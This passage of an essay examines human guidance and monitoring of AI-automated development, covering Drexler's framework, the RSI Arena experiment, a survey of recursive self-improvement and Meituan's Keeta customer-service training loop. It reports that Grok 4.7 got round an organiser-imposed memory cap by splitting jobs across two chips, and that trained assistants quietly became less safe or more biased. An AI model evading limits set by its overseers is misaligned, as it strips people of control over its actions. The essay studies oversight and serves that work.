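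Drexler then separates three things people do. Participation is work inside the development process, such as writing the code for an experiment, and the process may have to wait for it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results to steer research in a useful direction. Monitoring means watching what the systems do, what resources they use and what their products are capable of, so that people can intervene. Only participation takes place inside the loop, so developers who automate it to go faster can keep guidance and monitoring.

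He limited this argument to basic research on algorithms, training methods and tools. Applications affect people directly, and he expected many of them to need extensive human involvement. In 2023, he noted that the fast, self-accelerating basic research he had described hadn't yet happened.

RSI Arena was an attempt to build an application, so it can't confirm his claim about basic research, but it does show that the three roles can be separated. People took almost no part in the work itself. They guided the agents through the instructions and the votes, and monitored them through a public livestream, complete logs of their actions and tests of the finished assistants. The organisers stepped in once, after some agents reserved so much memory that chips stood idle. They limited each job to 64 gigabytes per chip. One minute later, Grok 4.7 switched its jobs from one chip to two, which let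 it reserve more memory than before.

The experiment gives less support to the claim that guidance causes no delay. The first round of voting lasted four days, longer than the training that followed, and the agents couldn't start that training until the votes were in. Training can continue while people vote, as it did in the 2017 robot experiments, where the policy kept training while raters worked through their queue. But training without waiting makes distribution shift worse. If development gets much faster and people don't judge any faster, developers will have to choose between slowing down for new judgments and relying on old ones.

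Drexler proposed some ways to use less human attention. A system could use news, law and fiction to learn a general model of what people approve of. It would then ask a person only when it expected people to care about a decision but couldn't predict what they would want. Other AI systems could criticise plans and warn of problems. These measures would reduce the number of questions people have to answer, as long as the system recognises which decisions people would care about.

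### What voters don't notice

Votes on a finished assistant reveal only the faults that voters notice, and most visitors to RSI Arena asked ordinary questions. Of the questions that the researchers could classify, 18% asked for analysis, 15% for an explanation, 13% for facts, and 12% each for advice and mathematics. People who ask such questions won't find out how the assistant responds to a request for help with a crime.

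MiniMax's assistant gained in its rating with voters while its score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5 (lower is safer). MiniMax hadn't trained on the votes, so they didn't cause the change, but the higher rating didn't reveal it either. More popular assistants weren't always less safe. DeepSeek's made by far the largest gain with voters, and its StrongREJECT score improved from 12.2 to 1.2.

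MiMo's assistant, which did train on votes, became more biased. Its score on BBQ, the test that showed a similar bias in Sparrow, fell from 84.7 to 56.5. When a question gave no basis for choosing between two people, the assistant now gave the right answer less than half the time. Voters are no more able to notice such a bias than Sparrow's raters were.

Votes can also fail to reflect an ability. The assistant that Muse Spark 1.3 trained solved two-thirds of the problems in a recent mathematics competition, far more than any other agent's assistant, but after the first six days voters ranked it eighth of the ten. It reasoned at length out of the voters' sight, and sometimes used up its limit before writing an answer. Voters were right to dislike getting no answer, but their low rating couldn't show that the assistant was good at mathematics.

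The same limitation can become an incentive if developers compete for users. Drexler warned that when demand measures success, "advice that maximizes appeal will often be harmful", and users' thumbs-up ratings had a similar effect on GPT-4o. But fixed tests can't simply replace votes. Agents found needless refusals and repetition in conversations that voters disliked, without anyone having to define a test for those faults first. In RSI Arena, the safety tests revealed the changes in MiniMax's and MiMo's assistants only after training. If the organisers had asked the agents to preserve safety and given them a way to measure it, the agents might have caught the problems.

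### Who approves the next version

In a July 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu sort research on self-improving AI into three groups by who checks each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test or a reward model drives the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the survey's 1,250 papers are about systems with a human on the loop.

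RSI Arena doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Nobody reviewed the agents' individual changes, and each agent picked its own final version, so a single round of training looks like a closed loop. But across rounds, people judged the results, and their judgments became training data. The agents also trained a smaller, separate model rather than themselves, and were no better at training afterwards. This would not count as recursive under the definition in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which requires the system doing the improving to get better at it and then use that gain in its next improvement.

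*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system with a human on the loop. Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, trained its own 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service. The model answers real customers, and a model from an outside company inspects its conversations around the clock. When the inspection confirms a failure, the system works out whether the model was at fault. Staff repair other causes, such as a broken tool. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and prepares a correction.

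The model then learns from a copy of itself that is given the diagnosis and the correction. The model itself gets neither, but training brings its decision at that point closer to the copy's. This method assigns credit to a single decision, and it worked where simpler methods failed. When the researchers trained on preferred and rejected answers instead, the model learned to hand customers over to a human agent immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the adopted method.

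A new version must pass three checks before it replaces the old one. First, its combined score from simulated cases and an inspection of those cases must be at least as high as the current version's. Second, it must perform well against GPT-5.4 with real customers. Third, a person must approve it. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it. The satisfaction figures matter because a model trained on an inspector's findings may learn only to avoid what the inspector flags.

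Company staff also keep control of the rules. Sparrow's designers would have had to find and relabel old judgments after changing a rule. Keeta's model instead receives the current rules with every conversation, and the system judges each past failure by the rules that applied at the time. Training on failures from several versions of the rules teaches the model to follow whichever version it is given, so staff can change a refund policy without waiting for the next round of training.

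Chen, Wang and Qu point out that their classification leaves out whether the aim itself is still right. Keeta's approver faces the same difficulty because the simulated cases come from the company's written procedures, so a model that follows a bad refund policy perfectly will pass them. If the inspecting model overlooks a kind of failure, that failure won't appear in the training data or the inspection scores, and the approver will probably learn of it only if enough customers complain.
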